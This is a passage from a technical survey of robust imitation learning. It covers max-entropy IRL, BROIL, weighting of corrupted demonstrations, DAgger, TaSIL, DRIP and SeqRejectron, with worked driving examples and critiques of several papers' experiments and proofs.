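Suppose a driver can take route A, B or C, and the only feature is whether the route uses the motorway, which A and B do. In the recordings, 80% of trips use it. A learner that gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.1 and C 0.2 matches this average, but the adversary can choose a demonstrator who always picks B when taking the motorway. The learner's expected log loss is then 2.16. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 1.05 however the adversary divides the 80% between A and B.

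The general argument works the same way. The maximum entropy solution gives each trip $\zeta$ with total features $\phi_\zeta$ the probability

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{w\cdot\phi_\zeta}}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log loss on a trip is therefore $\log Z(w)-w\cdot\phi_\zeta$. Its average depends only on the average features, which are the same for every permitted demonstrator, so the adversary cannot raise it. Any other learner does worse, because the adversary can reply with $P$ itself, and the distribution with the lowest log loss on trips drawn from $P$ is $P$.

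The vector $w$ acts as a reward. In the example, $w=\log 2$, so each motorway route is twice as likely as C. The proof assumes that both players can choose any distribution over trips, which a policy can do only if the environment is deterministic. With other losses, the adversary's best strategy maximises a generalised entropy that depends on the loss.

### From policies to visits

An earlier algorithm for this game, called double oracle, represented each player's strategy as a mixture of deterministic policies with a separate rule for every step. With $|A|$ actions, $|S|$ states and $T$ steps, there are $|A|^{|S|T}$ such policies. Two actions, ten states and five steps give $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. The algorithm starts with a few policies and repeatedly adds each player's best response to the other, but it may have to add exponentially many.

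Bashiri and colleagues instead use the probability of each state-action pair at each step, which takes only $2\times10\times5=100$ numbers per player in the same example. The total loss is then $\sum_t p_t^\top L\,q_t$, where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the vectors of these probabilities for the learner and the demonstrator, and the matrix $L$ contains the loss for each combination of pairs. The feature condition and the flow constraint are both linear, so the game is a convex problem with $|A||S|T$ variables per player. A policy that uses the same rule at every step needs only its discounted occupancy measure, which has $|A||S|$ variables. The log loss does not have this additive form, so the faster algorithm does not cover the maximum entropy case.

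Since $p_t$ describes the learner's own visits, this loss includes the states that the learner's mistakes lead to, which BC ignores. But the version with occupancy measures compares a random moment of the learner's trip with an independently chosen moment of the demonstrator's, so copying the demonstrator exactly may not minimize it. Suppose the demonstrator drives from position 0 to position 10, spending one step at each, and the loss is the distance between the two positions compared. Ignoring the discount, a learner that copies the trip exactly has an average loss of 3.64, while one that drives to position 5 and stays there has an average loss of 3.18.

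In a grid world, Bashiri and colleagues' algorithm trained faster than double oracle, taking 1.6 seconds versus 30.1 on the smallest problem (size 128) and 881 seconds versus 4,970 on the largest (size 5,500). Both reached nearly the same cost. The speed advantage fell from about 19-fold to under 6-fold, so double oracle's exponential worst case did not appear in these tests. In a second experiment, policies trained with the distance between positions as the loss picked the wrong action less often than those trained with 0–1 loss or a random loss.

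The highway experiment used a simulated three-lane road on which the learner could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The demonstrations came from a randomised policy, meant to imitate a noisy expert. Bashiri and colleagues compared their method with three older ones, on the original road and on four new ones. Their result curves show the method doing very well at both earning reward and avoiding wrong actions. Two of the older methods got worse as the number of demonstrations grew.

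This is limited evidence for the game itself. The loss matrix was random, and the tested policy was the best deterministic policy for the inferred reward $w$, not either player's strategy. The three older methods did not include maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, although the demonstrations came from one of its policies. All the problems were small and discrete.

### Hedging over what the demonstrator wanted

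Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. ROIL optimizes for the worst case among them, which can make a robot very cautious. For example, it might avoid a patch of red floor because it could be lava. Four years before ROIL, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced BROIL, a less pessimistic method designed to balance average and bad outcomes.

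BROIL starts from a probability distribution over reward functions. This can be a prior from earlier tasks or the result of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which gives more probability to rewards under which the demonstrated actions look good. If $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the policy's return under reward $R$, BROIL solves

$$\max_\pi\ \lambda\,\mathbb E_R[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)].$$

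Here CVaR is the average return over the worst reward functions with total probability $1-\alpha$. At $\lambda=1$ the policy optimises the average reward, and at $\lambda=0$ it optimises only the CVaR.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) shows the trade-off with a navigation task. A robot can take a shortcut across grass that might hide mud or holes. Crossing has a value of 50 with probability 0.4, 40 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each. The average is 5, so a planner that maximizes the average crosses. With $\alpha=0.95$, the CVaR is −500, and at $\lambda=0.9$ the objective is $0.9\times5-0.1\times500=-45.5$. The shortcut is then worth taking only if the distance it saves is worth more than 45.5. The trained robot drove straight across at high $\lambda$, partly avoided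 the grass at $\lambda=0.45$ and almost entirely avoided it at low $\lambda$.

BROIL's objective also has the form of DRO, with reward functions in place of states. It equals the worst expected return when an adversary can multiply each reward function's probability by any factor between $\lambda$ and $\lambda+(1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$, keeping the total probability at 1. For $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.95$, the factors range from 0.5 to 10.5. The ambiguity set contains only reweightings of the learner's beliefs about the reward, so if these beliefs give the true reward zero probability, every distribution in the set does too.

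With known dynamics and a finite number of states, BROIL is a linear program over occupancy measures. Brown and colleagues first used it to decide when to replace ageing parts in a factory, with 2,000 sampled cost functions. At $\lambda=1$ the policy never replaced a part, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. At $\lambda=0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones.

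In a second test, a single demonstration avoided the red cells in a grid but did not show how large their penalty was. When $\psi$ was the plain return, the most cautious policy ($\lambda=0$) took a shortcut through one red cell, because the white cells on the longer route might also carry penalties. When $\psi$ was the return minus the demonstrator's return, the most cautious policy avoided every red cell. Both versions did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and an older worst-case method. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised for.

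PG-BROIL, by Javed and colleagues, extends the method to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics. It runs the current policy, scores each trajectory under every sampled reward function, and finds the $1-\alpha$ fraction of reward functions under which the policy does worst. The next policy update multiplies the weight of these reward functions by $\lambda+(1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$ and the weight of the others by $\lambda$. PG-BROIL needs no more trajectories than ordinary reinforcement learning, but unlike BC, it has to run partly trained policies.

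In one test task, the learner had to collect rubbish while staying out of a grey border. In another, it had to move a robot arm to a target without crossing a region that no demonstration had entered. It received three comparisons between demonstrations for the first task and five for the second. PBRL learns the single most likely reward from such comparisons. Bayesian REX infers a distribution over rewards and optimises their mean, and PG-BROIL starts from the same distribution.

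| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in unknown region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BC | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The comparison with Bayesian REX best isolates the effect of hedging. In the rubbish task, the mean reward was about as high for standing in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so it gave little incentive to collect any. Many of the sampled rewards penalised the white area, and a policy that had to do reasonably well under all the samples collected rubbish. In the arm task, the demonstrations contained no information about the unknown region, yet its mean reward was positive, and the Bayesian REX policy often entered it.

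PG-BROIL also scored 23.9 in an Atari boxing game, where none of the five other methods scored above 1.7. For boxing and rubbish collection, Javed and colleagues reported the best value of $\lambda$, which was 0.3 in one and 0.8 in the other. Someone without access to the true reward could not choose $\lambda$ this way. Training also became unstable near $\lambda=0$. In the navigation task, the policy for $\lambda=0$ did worse than the one for $\lambda=0.2$, even on the bad cases that $\lambda=0$ was supposed to protect against.

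BROIL tolerates occasional mistakes by the demonstrator because its Bayesian inference treats good actions as likely rather than certain. But Brown and colleagues describe it as "not explicitly robust to bad demonstrations". A batch of corrupted trips would distort the distribution over rewards that BROIL uses for hedging.

### Giving corrupted demonstrations less weight

A more direct approach is to work out which demonstrations are bad and give them less weight. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, do this by giving each whole demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to $M$, the number of demonstrations that the user is prepared to trust. For the exponential policies they use, maximising entropy under feature matching is the same as minimising log loss, so their method amounts to

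$$\min_{w}\ \min_\pi\ \sum_d w_d\,\ell_d(\pi),$$

where $\ell_d$ is the average log loss on demonstration $d$. The weights favour the demonstrations that are easiest to fit together. DRO would maximise over $w$, so this is its opposite, and it resembles DORO's step of discarding the highest losses.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $M$. Suppose six drivers brake at an amber light and four accelerate. With $M=6$, the method selects the six who brake, because they agree perfectly. With $M=4$, the four who accelerate fit as well as any four who brake. With $M=8$, the method must include two who accelerate. If most drivers accelerate, the method selects them instead. Random behaviour is easier to detect, because random demonstrations disagree with each other as well as with the good ones.

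Hussein and colleagues found this pattern in a small grid world, where the method could reject random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones. In the main tests, it gave bad demonstrations zero weight, but accuracy still fell from 100% with only correct demonstrations to 92% with random ones added and 83% with adversarial ones added. In two simple control tasks, Mountain-Car and Acrobot, performance held up until the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, and then every method behaved almost randomly.

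A master's thesis by Mikulis-Borsoi (2026), *Optimal Robust Maximum Entropy Behavioral Cloning*, corrects errors in the earlier formulation and extends it to continuous actions. It chooses the demonstrations with a mixed-integer program, which guarantees the selection that best fits the objective for a given $M$ but does not guarantee that the selected demonstrations are correct. Mikulis-Borsoi reports better robustness in several settings, but also sensitivity to $M$ and failures when the non-experts make correlated errors, as the drivers at the amber light do.

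Another way to identify good demonstrations is to compare them with some that are known to be good. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to distinguish a small, verified reference set from the main dataset. If the classifier gives a trip a probability $d$ of coming from the reference set, its weight in BC is

$$\frac{d}{1-d},$$

limited to between 0.001 and 2. For a perfect classifier, the unlimited weight is the probability of the trip under clean driving divided by its probability in the main dataset. If 40% of trips are corrupted and easy to recognise, clean trips get a weight of about 1.67 and corrupted ones almost none. This is not DRO, because the method aims at one estimated distribution and has no adversary. What it must have in advance is the reference set, which in the experiments was 20% of the expert trips.

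Pandian and Baheri describe their error bound as independent of the corrupted share $\eta$, but this holds only if the upper limit $C$ on the weights is at least $1/(1-\eta)$. Their limit of 2 covers corruption up to 50%. Covering 90% would require a limit of 10, which would raise the factor $(1+C)^2$ in the classifier error term from 9 to 121.

Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated robots with 20% to 100% of the trajectories corrupted. It beat the best of three baselines in 93% of the settings and took only 4% longer to train than BC. With noise added to the actions in every training trajectory, the method kept HalfCheetah's return above 10,000, while BC's fell to about 2,500. This gap is hard to explain. If every trajectory is corrupted in the same way, there are no clean ones to favour, so the weights should be roughly equal and the method should perform about as well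 as BC. Training on the reference set cannot explain the gap either, because they say the policy does not train on it.

*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) limits the damage without a reference set. Its method splits the data randomly into batches of at most $1/(3\epsilon)$ records, where $\epsilon$ is the corrupted fraction, and evaluates a policy by its median batch. If 1% of records are corrupted, a batch of 33 has about a 72% chance of containing none, so most batches are clean and arbitrary errors in the others hardly affect the median. The paper proves that the error shrinks with more data at the same rate as for BC on clean demonstrations. The user must know an upper limit on $\epsilon$. Unlike DRO, the method ignores the worst batches, so a policy that fails only in rare bends could still have a good median.

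### Noisy observations

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, assume clean demonstrations and consider sensor errors that appear at deployment. They limit the policy's Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, because the action can change by at most $L_\pi$ times the change in the observation. Multiplying together a suitable norm of each layer's weights gives an upper limit on a neural network's Lipschitz constant, and their training adds a penalty whenever this product exceeds a chosen target.

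In the earlier steering model, the car moves from $x$ to $x-k(x+e)$ if the sensor misreads its position by $e$. With independent random errors, the standard deviation of the car's position equals that of the sensor error at $k=1$ and is about 58% of it at $k=0.5$. A lower Lipschitz constant therefore reduces the effect of random noise, but it doesn't correct a constant error. If the sensor always reads 5 centimetres too far to the right, the car ends up 5 centimetres too far to the left at both values of $k$.

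Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return the policy can lose when every observation may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. For a policy with random actions, it is

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,L_\pi\,\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total return cannot exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if $L_\pi\varepsilon$ is below 0.01. In the pole-balancing test, the error was 0.1 and the target constant 10. The limit also compares the policy only with itself on clean observations. A policy that always does the same thing has $L_\pi=0$ and loses nothing, however badly it copies the expert.

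The measured gains were moderate. Under the worst of three kinds of noise, average return rose from 1,394 to 2,200 on Walker2d, from 889 to 1,130 on Hopper, from 1,188 to 1,313 on a simulated humanoid, and from 186 to 207 on pole balancing. Results varied widely, with standard deviations above 1,400 on Walker2d and the humanoid, and each method had only four training runs. The method is related to Wasserstein DRO, which also penalises steep responses near the data, but it is not strictly DRO because it limits the policy's slope directly instead of minimising a worst-case expected loss. The user has to choose the Lipschitz target, and the guarantee requires a known limit on the noise.

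*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) addresses a different problem, noise in the recordings. Suppose the driver sees the lane clearly and steers with $k=1$, but the logger records a noisy position. If the noise has the same variance as the true position, the best linear fit to the records is $k=0.5$. On a road where the position's standard deviation is twice as large, the best fit to records from the same logger would be $k=0.8$. The rule BC learns therefore depends on the training distribution, even though the driver's rule is the same on both roads. More data does not correct this, and reweighting the records only makes BC learn a different wrong rule.

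Bo and Ghassami treat the noisy measurements as proxies for the hidden state and give conditions under which the demonstrations determine the target policy. Adding a second logger to the linear example shows how proxies can help. If its errors are independent of the first logger's errors and of the driver's commands, dividing the covariance between the command and the second reading by the covariance between the two readings cancels the errors and gives $-1$, the driver's rule. Following that rule with a noisy sensor is not always better, however, because $k=0.5$ kept the car steadier under random noise.

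The CausIL algorithm needs no rewards or further questions to the expert, but it needs measurements that satisfy its causal assumptions. It has no ambiguity set, so it is not a DRO method. On partly simulated patient data from a 2019 PhysioNet challenge, it handled distribution shift better than BC, whether or not BC used the noisy measurements.

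## Errors the learner brings on itself

Even when the sensor and logger work perfectly, the learner's own small mistakes can take the car to states the expert never visited. Most of the robust methods so far only reweight the recorded states.

### Why new weights do not teach recovery

In the earlier steering model, a command of $-kx$ moves a car that is $x$ off the middle of the lane to $(1-k)x$, and the driver uses $k=1$. Suppose the driver stays centred so well that $x=0$ in every record. A learner with $k=0$ never steers, and one with $k=-0.5$ steers away from the middle. Both give the right command in every record, so both have zero loss however the records are reweighted. If a gust then pushes the car 10 centimetres sideways, the driver's rule brings it back in one step. With $k=0$ it stays 10 centimetres off, and with $k=-0.5$ it is 76 centimetres off after five steps.

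A Wasserstein adversary that shifts the recorded positions sideways but keeps the original steering commands makes the learner's own errors worse, because the policy with the lowest worst-case loss then never steers.

Ross and colleagues saw the same problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human steered a kart around a track floating in space. Adding more training laps did not make the learned policies fall off less often, because the laps were all very similar. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

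### Letting the learner drive

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, collects the missing examples:

1. The expert drives, and BC trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The new pairs join the dataset, and BC trains the next policy on everything collected so far.
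4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

Early policies can fill the dataset with useless states, such as hundreds of frames of Mario standing at the same wall. DAgger therefore lets the expert take control at each step of round $i$ with probability $\beta_i$, which falls over the rounds. This made little difference in Mario, where halving $\beta_i$ each round gave an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, compared with 2,980 when the learner had full control from the second round.

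The guarantee uses the error rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the learner itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon .$$

To see why, suppose the expert drives a whole trip. In the next version of the trip, the learner drives the first step and the expert drives the rest. The learner then drives the first two steps, and so on until it drives the whole trip. Each change replaces one expert action with the learner's. The probability that the two actions differ is the learner's error rate at that step, and a difference raises the trip's total loss by at most $u$.

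If $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and the expert can recover from any mistake within five steps, then $u$ is at most 5 and the bound is 5, compared with 100 from the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. If the mistake puts the car in a ditch that the expert can't leave either, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the two bounds equal.

The full theorem says that after roughly $uT$ rounds, one of DAgger's policies satisfies

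$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. It assumes unlimited trips in each round, and $\epsilon_N$ is small only if some policy in the class can copy the expert on all those states. The proof requires a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property when the loss is strongly convex. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that online gradient descent on each new batch also qualifies. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them.

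In Super Tux Kart, with one lap per round, DAgger's policy never fell off the track after 15 rounds. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as an input. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depends on earlier guesses, so errors are less likely to compound.

DAgger is demanding for a human expert. A driver has to say how they would steer while a partly trained policy controls the car and steers it differently, perhaps towards a wall. A planning program can label states more easily, but the Mario planner had access to the game's internal state, which the learner didn't. The full-information expert of Gawas and colleagues had the same drawback.

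### Copying how the expert would react

Taylor Series Imitation Learning (TaSIL) needs no trips by a partly trained policy. It uses the derivatives of the expert's policy, which describe how the expert's action would change if the state were slightly different. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, compare them with the learner's derivatives at every state $x_t$ of a demonstrated trip:

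$$\ell_p(\pi)=\frac1{p+1}\sum_{j=0}^{p}\max_t\big\|\partial_x^j\pi(x_t)-\partial_x^j\pi^*(x_t)\big\|.$$

For $p=0$ this is a form of BC that penalises the largest error on the trip. For $p=1$ the loss also includes the error in the slope. In the steering model, the driver's slope is $-1$ everywhere and the slope of the learner that never steers is 0, so the learner's slope error is 1 even if every record has $x=0$.

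The analysis treats the learner as the expert plus a disturbance in the commands. It assumes that the expert is incrementally input-to-state stable. This means that trips from different starting points converge under the expert's policy, and that command errors of at most $\Delta$ move a trip by at most $\gamma(\Delta)$, where $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$. If $\Gamma$ is the largest distance between the learner's trip and the expert's, then $\Gamma$ is at most $\gamma$ of the largest command error on the learner's own trip. Training does not measure that error, but a Taylor expansion around the expert's trip limits it:

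$$\text{error on learner's trip}\le\text{error on expert's trip}+\text{slope error}\times\Gamma+O(\Gamma^2).$$

In the steering model, $\gamma(\Delta)=\Delta$ and the squared term vanishes. Suppose the learner's command is 1 centimetre off in the middle of the lane and its slope error is $m$. Then $\Gamma\le1+m\Gamma$, so the car strays at most $1/(1-m)$ centimetres. The bound is 2 centimetres for a slope error of 0.5 and 10 centimetres for 0.9. At a slope error of 1, the car might not steer back at all, so the 1-centimetre error could add up at every step.

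The number of derivatives the learner must match depends on how well the expert absorbs small disturbances. Suppose $\gamma(\Delta)=C\Delta^\nu$ for small $\Delta$. If $\nu>1$, the effect of a small error shrinks faster than the error itself, and matching the actions is enough. Otherwise the learner has to match derivatives up to an order $p$ with $p+1>1/\nu$. The number of demonstrations needed to bring the gap below $\varepsilon$, with failure probability $\delta$, grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-1/\nu}/\delta$. Halving the gap therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations at $\nu=1$ and four times as many at $\nu=0.5$. These rates assume that the policy class contains the expert. They don't give usable demonstration counts, because the proof shows only that one of the constants is below a million.

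Pfrommer and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial system with ten state variables and an adjustable $\nu$. In theory, losses of order 0, 1 and 2 should work down to $\nu=1$, $1/2$ and $1/3$ respectively, and performance deteriorated around those values. They then added first derivatives to BC, DAgger and DART on simulated bodies. DART adds noise while the expert is in control, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. The derivatives clearly improved all three methods on the harder tasks, and BC with derivatives nearly matched or beat standard DAgger and DART in every environment. On Swimmer, an easy task with a very robust expert, even plain BC came close to the expert, as predicted.

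Simchowitz and colleagues' result on exponential errors with continuous actions does not conflict with this, because it concerns learners that see only the expert's states and actions. TaSIL also uses the expert's derivatives, which may be hard to obtain. In these experiments the experts were neural networks, whose derivatives software can compute exactly. With other experts, one can estimate derivatives by changing the state slightly and querying the expert again, but a full first derivative takes at least one extra query per state variable, or 17 for Walker2d and 376 for the simulated humanoid. A log of a human driver's actions does not include the responses to these extra queries. The expert networks also used ReLU units, whose slopes jump, so they did not strictly meet the theory's smoothness condition.

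### Separating the policy's errors from the environment's

TaSIL assumes that the car responds at deployment as it did in the demonstrations. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, the December 2025 paper by Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, adds a second controller for wind, ice and errors in the model of the car. They call the combination DRIP, for Distributionally Robust Imitation Policy. The real system follows

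$$dX_t=\big[f(t,X_t)+g(t)u_t+\Lambda_\mu(t,X_t)\big]dt+\Lambda_\sigma(t,X_t)\,dW_t .$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the known model, $u_t$ is the command, $\Lambda_\mu$ is an unknown systematic disturbance, and $\Lambda_\sigma$ scales random noise $W_t$. The command is the sum of TaSIL's output and a correction from the second controller, $\mathcal L_1$ distributionally robust adaptive control ($\mathcal L_1$-DRAC).

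This controller continually predicts the car's state as it drives. At short intervals, it compares the prediction with the car's actual state and attributes the difference to a disturbance. If it predicts a move of 10 centimetres to the left and the car moves 12, it estimates the push that would explain the extra 2. A low-pass filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimate, and the controller subtracts the result from the command. The controller needs no training data, but it can directly cancel only disturbances that act along the same directions as its commands, so steering can offset a crosswind but not a headwind.

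The analysis splits the total error by inserting an imaginary car that follows the known model exactly. Let $x_t^*$ be the expert's state in that model, $x_t$ the TaSIL policy's state in the same model, and $X_t$ the real state under both controllers. By the triangle inequality,

$$\max_t\mathbb E\|X_t-x_t^*\|\le\underbrace{\max_t\mathbb E\|x_t-x_t^*\|}_{\text{policy part}}+\underbrace{\max_t\mathbb E\|X_t-x_t\|}_{\text{uncertainty part}}\le\rho_{\text{TaSIL}}+\rho_{\mathcal L_1}.$$

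The policy part shrinks as $\log n/n$ with the number $n$ of demonstrations, so going from 20 to 200 would make it about 5.7 times smaller. The uncertainty part does not depend on $n$, so more demonstrations alone can't bring the certificate below $\rho_{\mathcal L_1}$.

The certificate also places the real state distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the expert's. In DRO, the user normally guesses a radius and trains against it, but here engineers can calculate the radius in advance, and the controller is supposed to keep the distribution inside it. Wasserstein balls also suit small physical changes better than the total variation sets that DR-BC and BE-DROIL use.

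The assumptions are strong:

- Engineers know $f$ and $g$, and the model's error on the expert's trips is negligible.
- They know limits on how fast the unknown terms grow with the state. The push may grow in proportion to it, and the noise more slowly.
- Under the expert's policy, nearby trips in the known model converge at a known rate.
- The expert's and learner's policies are smooth, with known constants.
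- The TaSIL policy's trips in the model stay within limits that TaSIL's own training does not guarantee.

To meet the last condition, Gahlawat and colleagues measure the gap against the starting states in the training data instead of the wider population they came from. The proof of the policy part also appears incomplete. TaSIL's theorem limits the distance from the expert on a new trip with probability $1-\delta$, but DRIP applies that limit to the average distance over trips. If 99% of trips stay within 5 centimetres of the expert and 1% end up 100 metres away, the average distance is at least a metre. The proof would need a separate limit on how far the failed trips can stray from the expert.

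The test was a simulation with four state variables, 20 training trips and 100 test trips. TaSIL alone followed the expert in the known model but became unstable once the researchers added disturbances. Adding $\mathcal L_1$-DRAC kept the error bounded. Each state variable had its own control input, so the controller could counter a push in any direction, which a car's steering and pedals cannot do. Gahlawat and colleagues did not test plain BC with the same controller, so the experiment doesn't show how much TaSIL contributed.

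### A drone that must stay inside a boundary

DRIP trains the policy as if there were no disturbances. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, July 2026) also changes the training. It surrounds every demonstrated state with a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho_L$ and trains on the distribution in that ball where the learner's actions and derivatives differ most from the expert's.

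The expert gave no actions at these nearby states, so the method extrapolates them from the recorded action and its derivatives. In the steering model, a state recorded in the middle of the lane has a command of 0 and a slope of $-1$. When the adversary moves that state half a metre to the right, the target command becomes half a metre to the left. The adversary that keeps the old command would leave the target at 0. Extrapolation corrects this fault, at least where it is accurate.

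The second change is a penalty for approaching unsafe regions. Suppose that the safe states satisfy $n_c$ linear limits $c_j^\top x\le d_j$, and that $z$ is the next state that the model predicts. The penalty is zero as long as

$$c_j^\top z+\frac{\|c_j\|\,\rho_L}{\sqrt{\delta_s/n_c}}\le d_j\quad\text{for every }j,$$

where $\delta_s$ is the accepted risk. With two limits on position and $\delta_s=0.05$, the safety margin is about 6.3 times the radius. If $\rho_L$ were 0.02, the drone would have to plan to stay below 0.67 to respect a limit of 0.8.

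In the case study, a simulated drone with 12 state variables had to fly a horizontal circle of radius 0.8 while keeping both horizontal coordinates at or below 0.8. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan trained a small neural network on 10 expert trips of 150 points each. The network chose the next point on the path, and a separate controller stabilised the drone.

Standard TaSIL followed the circle well without disturbances but strayed from it when they were added. Adding $\mathcal L_1$-DRAC brought the drone back closer to the circle, but it still entered the unsafe region. It did so even in the undisturbed test, which suggests that the expert's circle left no margin. With both the new training and $\mathcal L_1$-DRAC, the drone followed most of the circle but cut inside it near the limits.

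Aboudonia and Hovakimyan show the flight paths but give no violation rates. Their final test introduces the robust loss and the safety penalty together, so the results do not show whether the robust loss was necessary. The penalty covers only one step ahead of the demonstrated states, and training may leave a violation in place if avoiding it would make the imitation much worse. The method therefore encourages safety but does not guarantee it. The radius $\rho_L$ should come from the certificate for $\mathcal L_1$-DRAC, but that certificate depends on the learned policy, which depends on the radius. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan leave this circular problem open and choose $\rho_L$ by experiment.

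### Stopping when the demonstrations run out

If a car has only dry-road demonstrations and no usable model of snow, the safest action in snow may be to pull over. Goel and colleagues studied when a learner should stop in this way. Their learner receives $m$ labelled trips from the training environment and $n$ trips by the same expert in the new environment. The trips from the new environment show the states but not the actions, like dashcam footage without steering commands. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, returns a policy and a rule for when to stop.

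For deterministic policies, the algorithm keeps every policy in the class $\Pi$ that agrees with all the labelled actions. It picks one of these as the driver and a small group as validators. The car stops the first time any validator would choose a different action from the driver. On snow, one policy that fits the dry-road data might brake early and another late, and either could be the expert's.

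The validators must disagree with the driver no later than the expert would, but the algorithm doesn't know which policy is the expert's. If we draw $K+1$ policies at random from those that fit, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree on a given trip, so the probability that a particular one is strictly first is at most $1/(K+1)$. With nine validators and one expert, the expert is strictly first with probability at most 10%. A game-theoretic argument extends this from randomly drawn experts to any expert in the set.

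The theorem has a tolerance $\eta$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Leaving out a small computational error, the learner satisfies

$$\text{stopping rate in training}\le\frac{2Z}{m},\qquad\text{regret in deployment}\le C_{\max}\Big(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\Big),$$

$$Z=\big(\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil\lceil2/\eta\rceil+1\big)\log|\Pi|+\log(5/\delta).$$

Regret is the learner's expected cost before stopping minus the expert's cost under the same stopping rule, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of a trip. With a million policies ($|\Pi|=10^6$), $\delta=0.05$, $\eta=0.1$ and 100,000 trips of each kind, the learner stops on at most 3.9% of trips in the training environment, and its regret in the new environment is at most 22% of $C_{\max}$. With the best $\eta$ and $n$ trips of each kind, both bounds shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$.

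Neither bound depends on how much the two environments differ, so there is no radius to choose. The algorithm checks its validators on the expert's snow trips, not the learner's. This is enough because the learner is in the same states the expert would be in until it first acts differently. For the same reason, the trip length affects the bounds only through $C_{\max}$ and the size of the policy class.

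The drawback is that the learner may stop very often in the new environment. A car that pulls over whenever it starts to snow has zero regret. Goel and colleagues can limit the stopping rate there only if the environments are close in total variation, and the limit includes an extra penalty because the learner's own actions can lead it to states where the validators disagree. The basic guarantee also ignores what happens after stopping, which matters if the car stops in the fast lane. In a second version, the learner hands control back to the expert, and the guarantee covers losses over the whole trip, including the risk of handing over a car that is already skidding.

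A small policy class can also cause errors, because it has few policies that can disagree, and the car may carry on in snow when the expert would act differently. This can happen only if the class does not contain the expert. If the best policy in the class differs from the expert on a fraction $\Delta$ of trips, the bounds gain a term of order $\sqrt\Delta$, which is about 0.1 for $\Delta=0.01$.

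When experts act randomly, each validator adds up its differences from the driver over the trip, and the car stops when any total passes a threshold. Goel and colleagues proved that the number of labelled demonstrations must then grow at least as $1/\varepsilon^3$ to bring both the stopping rate and the regret below $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for deterministic policies.

They tested this version in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with 30 labelled trips without wind and 30 unlabelled trips with wind. Over 20 trials with three validators and a suitable threshold, the learner rarely handed over to the expert without wind, handed over much more often with it, and had a lower cost than plain BC. Some of that improvement came from the expert, who flew the rest of the trip after a handover. They picked the validators with a heuristic, so the theorem does not apply directly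 to this test.

### What each approach needs

| Approach | Expert access | System model | Target data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Labels for every state the learner reaches | None, but the learner must practise | The learner's own trips | Extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, for strongly convex losses |
| TaSIL | Demonstrations and derivatives from a stable expert | None | None | Gap to the expert's trip shrinks with more demonstrations under unchanged dynamics |
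| DRIP | As for TaSIL | Known model and limits on its errors | None | Average gap of at most $\rho_{\text{TaSIL}}+\rho_{\mathcal L_1}$, subject to the gap in the proof |
| Aboudonia and Hovakimyan | As for TaSIL | Known linear model; radius chosen by experiment | None | None for safety, only a penalty |
| SeqRejectron | Labelled demonstrations | None | The expert's trips without actions | Rare stops in training and low regret before stopping under any dynamics shift |

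## Preference optimisation when preferences change

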